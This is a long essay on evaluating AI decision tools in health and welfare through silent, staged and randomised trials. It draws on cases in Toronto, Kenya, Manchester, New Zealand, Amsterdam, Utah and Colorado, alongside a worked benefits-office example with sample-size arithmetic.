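The model has to work on the live data it would receive in ordinary use. Readings from real monitors can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all, and a test on tidy historical records may not reveal these problems. The researchers also have to keep the system unchanged while the trial runs, or the results will come from a mixture of versions. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for silent trials in pathology, therefore defines a silent trial as a test of a "frozen" system.

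Somebody then has to judge the right answer independently. In the Toronto plan, this is a medical trainee who works in the unit but isn't responsible for patients while taking part. At the bedside, the trainee scans a code and enters their own estimate of the risk. The tablet shows the model's estimate only after that, and the trainee can correct it and comment on it. Seeing the model's estimate first would probably influence the trainee's own. Recording an answer before and after also lets the researchers measure how much the model's estimate changes people's answers.

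At the benefits office, an experienced assessor could reread denials without knowing which ones the checker had flagged. The assessor would need to include some unflagged files, because reading only the 200 flagged denials would reveal the 60 wrong ones among them but not the 40 that the checker missed. If the assessor also reread 200 of the other 800, chosen at random, about 10 would be wrong, which implies about 40 among all 800. With a sample of this size, though, the estimate could easily be 20 or 60.

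The office should also compare groups of applicants, as the Toronto researchers planned to do by age and first language. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wrong denials went to people who speak English well and 20 to people who don't. The checker might catch 54 of the first 80 and only 6 of the other 20. Its overall catch rate would still be 60%, but it would miss most of the wrong denials given to the people who find it hardest to appeal.

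Finally, the office needs to decide before the trial what result would justify going live. It might require the checker to catch at least half of all wrong denials and at least 40% in each language group. A manager who sets the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to use a product the office has already bought. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for managing medical AI, also calls for a way to reverse the decision and named people responsible for it. It adds that success in silent use does not by itself justify switching a system on.

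### The kidney model that failed on new patients

An earlier silent trial at the same Toronto hospital found a fault that tests on past patients had missed. Infants with hydronephrosis have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Some need surgery and others recover without it, but doctors may need catheters and radioactive tracers to tell them apart. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model designed to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

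The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data, but 0.50 when the team ran it silently on new patients between August and December 2020. At the threshold they had chosen, it flagged every kidney, including all 387 that were not obstructed.

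The team first suspected that the patients were the cause, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the trouble came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. The team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, where it scored 0.91.

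Clinicians would probably have noticed a model that flagged everybody, so this fault might not have harmed many infants. A model that failed only on images from one machine would have been harder to notice, and the researchers checked for that. They also compared boys with girls. The corrected model caught every obstructed kidney among the girls, but that result is based on only six ultrasound observations. A subgroup check can be too small to be reassuring even when the trial as a whole is large enough.

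### What published silent trials measure

Few published silent trials seem to be this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) searched for articles published between 2015 and 2025 and identified 891, of which 75 qualified. According to *STEP*, these came from 16 countries. Nearly all of them reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients, and the quality of those checks varied greatly. The studies also included relatively little about how staff would use the system or about involving the people it would affect.

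Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines existed for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants these trials to become mandatory. She also leads CANAIRI, an international group that is developing guidance. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's plans. The guidance should probably come before any mandate, because without it a hospital could meet the requirement by running a model for a week and counting its outputs.

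A trial in Greater Manchester shows why researchers skip the hardest step, confirming the true outcomes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024, to decide which findings should move an X-ray up the queue. Finding out which patients had cancer would have taken long follow-up, so the researchers assumed that 1% did. They estimated how many cancers the system would catch from a separate set of 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer, and their preferred settings flagged 95.9% of those.

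The shortcut was reasonable for estimating the extra workload, since assuming 0.5% or 2% instead hardly changed the rate of false alarms. It was a much weaker test of safety. A radiologist had already reported something abnormal on the X-rays of all 1,282 past patients, so the trial couldn't show whether the system would catch cancers that radiologists miss. The researchers also estimated that 99.95% of the X-rays the system didn't flag were free of detectable cancer. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because on their own assumption it would be 99% for a system that never flagged anything.

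### Why hidden outputs reveal so little about staff

After a month of shadow mode, the benefits office would expect 40 wrong denials per month once the checker goes live, even if caseworkers would then become less careful and raise the total to 110. A longer shadow trial wouldn't correct the forecast, because caseworkers would make the 70 extra errors only once they knew that a checker was reading their files.

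Staff can also make a safeguard less useful by ignoring it. Before the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, Penda Health gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers and ran it in shadow mode for the others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits across the two groups. Because the software logged the hidden alerts, the researchers could see how often officers without the tool finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

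At first, seeing the alerts made little difference, and both groups left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed officers how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to about 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool also had longer consultations, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Shadow mode alone would not have revealed the need for coaching or the longer consultations, which could lengthen queues in a busy clinic.

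People also adapt over time. Among officers who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. The officers seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the checker flagged them. Some may simply have learned to write notes that avoided a red response, but physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from also found 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The officers therefore adapted in the opposite direction from the caseworkers in the benefits-office example, and a shadow trial would have underestimated the benefit.

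It can be hard to tell whether a hidden warning was right. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that some apparent false alarms may be emergencies that clinicians noticed and prevented on their own. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so their reference answers partly reflect surgeons' habits. Checking the system is even harder in hiring, because if an employer rejects an applicant whom the hidden system favoured, nobody learns how well that applicant would have done the job. It is easier at the benefits office, where an assessor can compare each file with the rules, unless the document that would prove the claim is missing.

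Outputs can also leak to the people making decisions. The Toronto evaluators work beside the doctors who treat the same children, and one of them might mention a worrying score or stay at a bedside longer than usual. At Penda, an officer with AI Consult wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Such spillover would make the two groups more alike and the tool look less useful. The benefits office could reduce the risk by using an assessor from another office. Caseworkers might still hear that somebody was rereading their files and become more careful, so the trial would no longer measure their ordinary work.

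Shadow mode is still a useful test despite these limits, because it can rule out a bad system before anyone relies on it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) rightly says that silent running tests technical and workflow fit, and that measuring benefit requires a separate comparison. For the checker, that comparison is a live trial that limits how many applicants are exposed.

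### Acting on a hidden warning

If the checker works, the shadow trial leaves 60 households without money they are entitled to while the office has a warning about each of them. The households are no worse off than they would be without the trial, but the office is in a different ethical position because it now knows where its mistakes are likely to be.

At Penda, staff filed five patient safety reports about the group whose alerts were hidden. In three cases, AI Consult had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the officer had seen and followed them. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden alerts had called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

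An ethics committee had approved the study and accepted that patients would receive the same care as without the research. Visible alerts didn't guarantee safety either. An infant in the other group died after AI Consult raised several red alerts, although the display was unreliable at that stage and the officer may never have seen them. Following up every hidden warning was also impractical, because at a rate of 40%, about 7,600 visits in the shadow group would have ended with one.

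Still, Penda trusted the alerts enough to show them to half of its officers, so it couldn't claim it had no reason to believe them. One could reply that Penda could have switched the checker off for the comparison group, and the same patient would have died with no warning on record. It seems perverse to blame an organisation more for recording a warning than for never producing one, and such blame would lead organisations to prefer knowing less.

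I think the reply is right about blame but overlooks that the warning lets the organisation help a particular person, sometimes with very little effort. Whether it has a duty to help should depend on how reliable the warning is, how serious and urgent the danger is, and how much harm a mistaken response would do. An untested cancer alert could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, whereas rereading a benefits file doesn't hurt the applicant. In the benefits office, 30% of flagged denials are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. That difference easily justifies rereading the flagged files, but not paying every flagged claim automatically.

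An organisation can also make it impossible to act on what the system finds. In Manchester, the researchers anonymised the data before analysing it, so they could not have traced a patient if the system had flagged a tumour that a radiologist missed. At the rate they assumed, about 138 of the X-rays showed a detectable cancer. Radiologists reported on the X-rays as usual and presumably found most of these cancers. The hospitals treated the project as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethical approval. An ethics board could have asked for someone independent to keep a key linking results to patients, which would have protected privacy almost as well.

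Delayed review is a good remedy for the benefits office. The caseworker issues the denial as usual, and the office records it before anyone sees the checker's flag. A separate reviewer then reads the flagged files and reverses the wrong denials. The office still learns what its caseworkers decide without the checker, and the 60 households get their money.

How long the households wait depends on how often the office opens the flags. If it opens them at the end of a 30-day month, the households wait 15 days on average, or 900 days in total. Opening them weekly reduces the total to 210 days, and opening them each morning reduces it to about 60, not counting the time the review takes. There is little scientific reason to wait, because the caseworker's decision is already on record. The main danger of opening the flags sooner is that caseworkers will notice the reversals, perhaps because an applicant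 calls to thank them, and start to rely on the second reviewer. The trial would then no longer be silent, and the 70 extra errors could begin to appear.

Delayed review also misses the 40 wrong denials that the checker didn't flag. The assessor should find about 10 of these by sampling unflagged files, and the office must correct them immediately because they are now known mistakes, not just predictions. The other 30 households would still have to appeal.

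For a patient with chest pain, even a one-day delay is too long. A clinic could ask an independent doctor to watch for the few alerts that signal immediate danger and to contact the treating clinician if an alert looks correct. The researchers could still count the alert as correct or mistaken, but they could not see what would have happened to that patient without the warning. They should accept this limitation and state in the plan which alerts will be passed on to the treating clinician.

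### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

In 2014, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development proposed a shadow trial that would give every baby born in 2015, about 60,000, a score for the risk of abuse. The scores would come from maternity, benefit and child protection records, which researchers would link every week or fortnight for two years. They would then check how many high-scoring children had come to the authorities' attention.

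The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study and wrote on the briefing paper, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She believed that officials meant to withhold help from children at risk to see whether the predictions came true. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O’Loughlin, 2022) says the ministry did not intend this. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* states that police and child protection staff would have continued to act on reports as usual. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model, said the children would have received exactly the same services without the study.

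Dare's reply answers the charge of withholding help, but not the harder objection that the state would have had a list of children it considered in danger and not acted on it. The ministry recognised this risk in its own ethics application, as McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*. New Zealand's Children's Commissioner doubted that any ethics committee would have approved the plan, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). The ministry withdrew the application on Tolley's instructions soon after submitting it, before any committee had decided.

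Acting on the scores would have been much harder than rereading a benefits file. In an earlier test on 57,986 children from families receiving benefits, the model had an AUROC of 0.76, so about a quarter of the time it would rank a child who was later maltreated below one who was not. Nevil Pierse, a statistician who reviewed the work critically at the ministry's request, said that even children in the highest-risk 1% would probably not suffer abuse. That group would include 600 of every 60,000 babies. Visiting all 600 families with suspicion would have wronged most of them, but doing nothing could have left some children in serious danger. The ministry could have offered the families voluntary support, but if that support had prevented abuse, correct predictions would have looked like false alarms.

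The ministry had also commissioned a review from Aron Shlonsky, a social work professor in Melbourne, who called the research protocol "very compelling". He thought the model could reduce individual bias and help direct scarce services, but only if effective help followed a high score. His condition makes a purely observational study harder to defend, because it would have produced the scores without providing the help.

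The ministry could have learned much of what it wanted to know from children whose outcomes were already on record. A test on old cases can't show whether live data feeds will work, but it doesn't produce a list of babies who may need help now. After the study was stopped, the ministry planned a test on about 20 anonymised past cases, in which some social workers would see the score and others would not. That is far too few cases to measure the model's accuracy, but the test could show how social workers responded to a score, which two years of silent observation could not have done.

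### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was a model meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Its developers added a safety intervention, a correction to remove bias. The city tested the system first without affecting decisions and then on live applications.

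The model scored applicants on 15 items, including their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to abandon the project, saying it threatened people's rights in order to find a small number of irregularities. The council's comments led the developers to remove age and some other items, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, but the city went ahead with the project.

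For the consequence-free test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged. Whatever they found had no effect on the applicants. This was close to shadow mode, although the applications had already come in before the model scored them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model:

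| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the second measure, as they were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. It was biased against Dutch applicants on the third, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That was a sensible choice for people who might be investigated, but improving one measure can make another worse. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women.

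The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 50 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The developers can count each of the 50 as 1.1 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.92, so that both groups have 55. They then adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction, so that each group has 45 who did not deserve investigation. The model no longer learns that non-Western applicants are more suspicious on average.

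In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the difference between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that the model could still treat smaller groups, such as migrant women, unfairly.

According to the city's own documents, the live pilot began in April 2023 and ended in either July (the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*) or August (openresearch.amsterdam). Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

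The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer. The share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

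Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a rate 22% higher among women would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. The city's evaluation found the bias analysis inconclusive. It also found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse's account is much less favourable.

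The pilot was badly designed to settle this disagreement because it had no proper comparison group. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the old screening. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications, but this probably refers to the employee who, according to the Algorithm Register, checked applications after the model had labelled them. That employee's checks might prevent a needless investigation, but they couldn't show whom caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

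A second silent test would have suited Smart Check better at this stage. Caseworkers could have continued to screen every application while the corrected model scored the same ones without showing them the results. The city would have had its comparison group and could have seen the reversed bias and the excess of flags before they affected anyone. Experts would still have had to examine some of the applications that only the model flagged, preferably using the existing file, without demanding bank statements or visiting homes. The Toronto researchers took this extra step with their corrected kidney model. Lighthouse describes no such step in Amsterdam, where the corrected model went into live use.

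The project's manager wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

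## Live trials that limit who is exposed

A live trial of the checker puts applicants at risk as soon as caseworkers know about it. The benefits office can still decide how many applicants to expose, and to what. Reviewers want to keep exposure low, but some ways of limiting it make the trial less likely to detect the harm they are worried about.

### A checker that can only reverse denials

The office can start by restricting the checker so that it may stop a denial before the letter goes out, or lead a second reviewer to reverse one afterwards, but may never turn an approval into a denial. A mistaken flag then wastes a reviewer's time but does not harm the applicant. In Amsterdam, by contrast, a mistaken flag could lead to a demand for bank statements.

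This restriction doesn't protect the 35 households that newly lose their benefit when caseworkers become less careful. Delayed review protects them better, and an office could keep it permanently, although caseworkers would probably find out eventually.

The safer way to err also depends on the decision. It makes sense to let the checker err towards paying a claim, because a wrong payment costs the state money, while a wrong refusal can leave a family without food. With medicines, saying yes can be dangerous, because a patient may go on taking a drug that has started to harm them.

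### Human approval of every output

Utah is testing an AI system, built by the company Doctronic, on that kind of decision. Patients who want to renew a prescription answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in their health, and the system decides whether to renew it. It can renew 191 common drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, for up to 90 days at a time, but it can't prescribe controlled drugs or start or change a treatment. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to renew prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

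The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a pilot that uses physician review as its safety intervention and plans to remove most of that review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

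The agreement does not require an ethics board's approval. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live, and 11 of its 14 members called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The physician's review was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but that reason won't apply once physicians review only a sample of renewals.

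Patients must receive notice and give consent to join, and they can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a prescription renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician.

The results from the first five months look good, though the company's own physicians supplied the data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of those, and neither physician would accept 22. The 97% figure is generous to the system because it counts a renewal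 as appropriate even when only one of two physicians accepts it.

Physicians also thought that 31% of the system's refusals to renew were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier results would no longer describe the version in use. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, suggest that organisers of AI trials should define in advance which changes they may make, and test each new version before using it. In their example of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, engineers run the corrected version silently for seven days. After a substantial change, Utah could similarly require physicians to approve every renewal again for a while.

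About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if none of 250 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 250, or 1.2%. Physicians were also there to stop bad renewals, so the record reflects their work as well as the system's. How often they stopped one is a better guide to what will happen without them.

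If 3% of the system's renewals were inappropriate, 30 patients in 1,000 renewals would get a drug they should not have, and a 5–10% sample would find two or three of them. The review rate at the intermediate stage therefore matters, but accounts of it differ. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for those 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. A board that had approved a fixed plan would have to approve a change from full review to 10%. In Utah, the director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

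The pilot also has no control group. The licensing board argues that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment, whereas Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If Doctronic is right, its system might be safer than ordinary practice, because it asks every patient about side effects. To find out, Utah would have to compare the pilot's patients with people who renew their prescriptions in the usual way, rather than measure how often physicians agree with the AI.

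In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. The pilots also have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which should make their results easier to trust than figures from a company's own physicians.

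### A small random share of cases

The benefits office could instead use the checker on a random 5% of denials, or 50 a month. Even if caseworkers relaxed as much on those files as they would if it were used on every denial, only three or four more households a month would lose their benefit.

But caseworkers probably wouldn't relax as much. Someone who meets the checker in one file out of 20 has little reason to depend on it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of an AI tool into parts that make this problem easier to see. In the benefits office, counting wrong denials per 1,000, these are:

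- the immediate effect, when careful caseworkers first get the checker: 60 fewer;
- the habituation effect, as they get used to it: 70 more;
- the global effect, which is the sum of those two: 10 more;
- the skilling effect, when caseworkers who are used to the checker lose it, compared with caseworkers who never had it: 70 more.

In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people rely on a tool more as they use it for a larger share of their decisions. A long trial that randomises individual cases then measures

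immediate effect + share of cases with the tool × habituation effect.

They built the model for tools that recommend a decision. Applied to the checker, it gives very different answers depending on the size of the share:

| Share of denials with the checker | Change in wrong denials per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 56 or 57 fewer |
| 50% | 25 fewer |
| 100% (full use) | 10 more |

The smallest trial is the safest for applicants while it lasts, but it is also the most likely to lead the office to adopt a harmful checker. Running the checker on a small share of cases is still a sensible way to find software faults or badly worded flags, but it can't show how people will behave when they encounter the checker every day.

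### Randomising applicants, caseworkers or offices

The table assumes that caseworkers know which files have the checker and stay careful with the rest. If they can't tell, they may relax on every file. Suppose the office randomises 1,000 applicants, and each caseworker handles some from both groups. If the caseworkers relax on all of them, the control group of 500 would have 85 wrong denials instead of 50, and the checked group would have 55. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred trials, so the office would conclude that the checker works very well. But there would be 140 wrong denials that month, compared with 100 before the trial.

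The office should notice this if it looks at the previous month's total. A better design randomises caseworkers, so that half always work with the checker and the other half never do. The figures of 50 wrong denials in the control group and 55 in the checked group depend on that separation. Researchers often ignore the problem. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over time.

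Caseworkers who share a room also talk to each other, and a manager may move files between desks when someone is ill. Randomising whole offices avoids most of this and makes a staged rollout possible. If a state has ten offices of the same size, two chosen at random could start using the checker each month while the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. If caseworkers became less careful as soon as they had the checker, 140 households would newly lose their benefit in the first month, compared with 700 if all ten offices started together.

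A staged rollout is usually attractive because everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but that is a benefit only if the safeguard works. Under this timetable, all ten offices would have the checker by the fifth month, perhaps before anyone could detect a modest rise in errors. A reviewer should therefore require an explicit decision to continue before each step, rather than letting the rollout proceed unless someone stops it.

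Which offices start also matters. Fosset and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists' accuracy in a large study of past images. But in Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or stop responding. If the state starts with its best-equipped office because the manager is enthusiastic, it may not discover such problems until late in the rollout.

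Wang and Baiocchi propose an extension of the staged rollout, called a stepped double wedge. Some caseworkers always have the checker, some never do, some gain it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the checker's immediate effect from habituation and measures what happens when the checker is removed. However, the design needs many people. In simulations where users grew more reliant on a tool, it needed about 175 decision-makers when prior use had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 when the influence was weak, before it gave more accurate estimates than randomising individual decisions.

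It is also the hardest of these designs to justify to applicants, because measuring the skilling effect means taking the checker away from caseworkers who have come to rely on it. Without the checker, 170 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong. A reviewer should allow this only if somebody rereads all of those caseworkers' denials.

### How many cases a trial needs

A reviewer who asks for a small trial is trying to limit the number of people it can harm. But a trial also has to be big enough to answer its question. If the two groups have error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of cases needed in each group is

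7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (its significance level). If caseworkers stay alert and wrong denials fall from 10% to 4%, this gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 280.

If they relax and wrong denials rise from 10% to 11%, the office needs far more:

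7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 14,700.

With 280 cases in the checked group, about 20 households would newly lose their benefit if caseworkers relaxed. With 14,700, more than 1,000 would.

These figures treat every denial as independent, which is wrong if the office randomises caseworkers. One caseworker may be more careful than another, so 50 denials from the same person tell the office less than 50 denials from different people. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation. If it is 0.02 and each caseworker has 50 cases, the office must multiply the sample by

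1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98.

The smaller trial then needs about 550 cases per group, or 12 caseworkers. The larger one needs about 29,000 cases, or nearly 600 caseworkers, but the office has only 20 in all.

Running the trial for longer helps only up to a point. With ten caseworkers in each group, the office could detect the large fall in under six weeks. But however many files they handle, each group can never provide more information than 500 independent cases (10 ÷ 0.02), so the office would never reliably detect the rise to 11%. It could improve its chances by measuring each caseworker's error rate before the trial and adjusting for it, or by recruiting other offices.

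Randomising offices requires an even larger sample. Even if the correlation within an office were only 0.01, the multiplier for 1,000 cases per office would be almost 11. Each group would need four offices to detect the large fall and over 160 to detect the small rise in a single month.

A reviewer therefore shouldn't accept "no significant difference" from a small trial as evidence of safety. It is more useful to ask how large an increase in harm the trial could detect. With 280 independent cases per group, wrong denials would have to rise from 10% to about 18% to be detected.

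The office can also make a small trial much more informative by counting wrong denials before the second reviewer reverses any. The total after review rises by only one percentage point because the second reviewer corrects most of the caseworkers' new errors. Before review, the rate is 17% among relaxed caseworkers and 10% in the control group. Detecting that difference takes about 370 independent cases per group instead of 14,700. With ten caseworkers in each group, the office would need about 140 denials from each, or just under three months of work. It should begin counting only after the caseworkers have had time to get used to the checker.

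An assessor has to reread the denials to find the wrong ones, and the office must then correct them. This takes staff time, but a reviewer can reasonably insist on it because it lets the office detect the most likely harm without exposing thousands of applicants.

### Lotteries for borderline cases

Sometimes the office already knows that some people should get the safeguard and is unsure only about others. Suppose the checker ranks all 1,000 denials by how likely they are to be wrong, and the office ordinarily reviews the top 200. It could always review the top 150, never review the bottom 750, and toss a coin for each of the 100 in between. If 15 of those 100 denials are wrong, the coin tosses would leave seven or eight of them without a second review.

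This design is a fair and cheap way to decide whether to hire another reviewer, since it shows how many more mistakes the office would catch by reviewing cases further down the list. But every caseworker still works with the checker, so the design can't show whether they have become less careful. The results also apply only to cases near the cut-off.

An organisation can learn something even without random assignment, by comparing people just above a cut-off with people just below it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of this kind, which found that Wisconsin schools' warnings that a pupil might drop out had only small effects. The study lacked data on what teachers did after receiving the warnings, so it could do little to explain the result.

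The economist Yusuke Narita proposed a more elaborate lottery in 2021. Each participant gets the same amount of imaginary money to spend on chances of receiving the treatments they prefer. A treatment costs less for people it is likely to help more. This makes people more likely to get a treatment that suits them, but assignment is still partly random for everyone, so researchers can compare similar people who got different treatments. Narita tried the method on data from an experiment with cleaner water sources in Kenya.

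A simplified version for the benefits office could use predicted benefit alone. Suppose again that 52 of the 100 wrong denials went to 200 applicants who find it hard to produce documents. The office can check 500 files, so it gives each of the 200 an 80% chance of the checker and each of the other 800 a 42.5% chance:

200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.425 = 500.

If the checker catches 60% of mistakes and caseworkers stay alert, the office would correct about 37 wrong denials on average, compared with 30 in an ordinary trial.

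The analysis has to allow for the unequal chances. A simple comparison would understate the effect because the checked group contains more of the difficult files. It would show wrong denials falling by about a third, from 7.6% in the control group to 5% in the checked group. Comparing checked and control files separately within the 200 and the 800, then weighting the two results by those numbers, gives the true fall from 10% to 4%.

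This works well when informed people are confident that the safeguard does no harm and want to know how much it helps. It is riskier with the checker. If caseworkers become careless, the new mistakes may well fall on complicated files with missing documents, and the office would have deliberately exposed those applicants the most. Their preferences wouldn't protect them either, because applicants can't predict how a caseworker will behave.

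### What live trials have found

Few live trials have tested safety interventions. Most studies test a decision aid, which gives someone a prediction or recommendation before they decide. Of the trials in this table, only the Kenyan one tested the kind of safeguard the benefits office wants to use.

| Trial | What it tested | What the organisers randomised | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
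| Clinics in Kenya | A checker for clinicians' work | Clinical officers | The clinical officer |
| Child protection in Colorado | A decision aid | Households | A team of social workers |
| Pretrial release in Wisconsin | A decision aid | Cases | One judge |
| Job interviews | An automated interviewer | Applicants | A recruiter |
| Advice at Georgia State University | A decision aid with intensive advising | Students | An adviser |
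| Prescriptions in Utah | An automated decision-maker | Nothing | The AI system, with a physician's approval at first |

The Colorado trial is unusually valuable because it measured harm to the people affected. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a team of social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. Teams could see the score only for randomly chosen households. They could ignore it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

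The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but not more of them. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and a combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This result is encouraging but not very secure. Chance alone would produce an effect on the index at least that large 4.6% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six hospital measures in advance, but not the index that combined them. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups also seemed to shrink, but those changes were not statistically significant.

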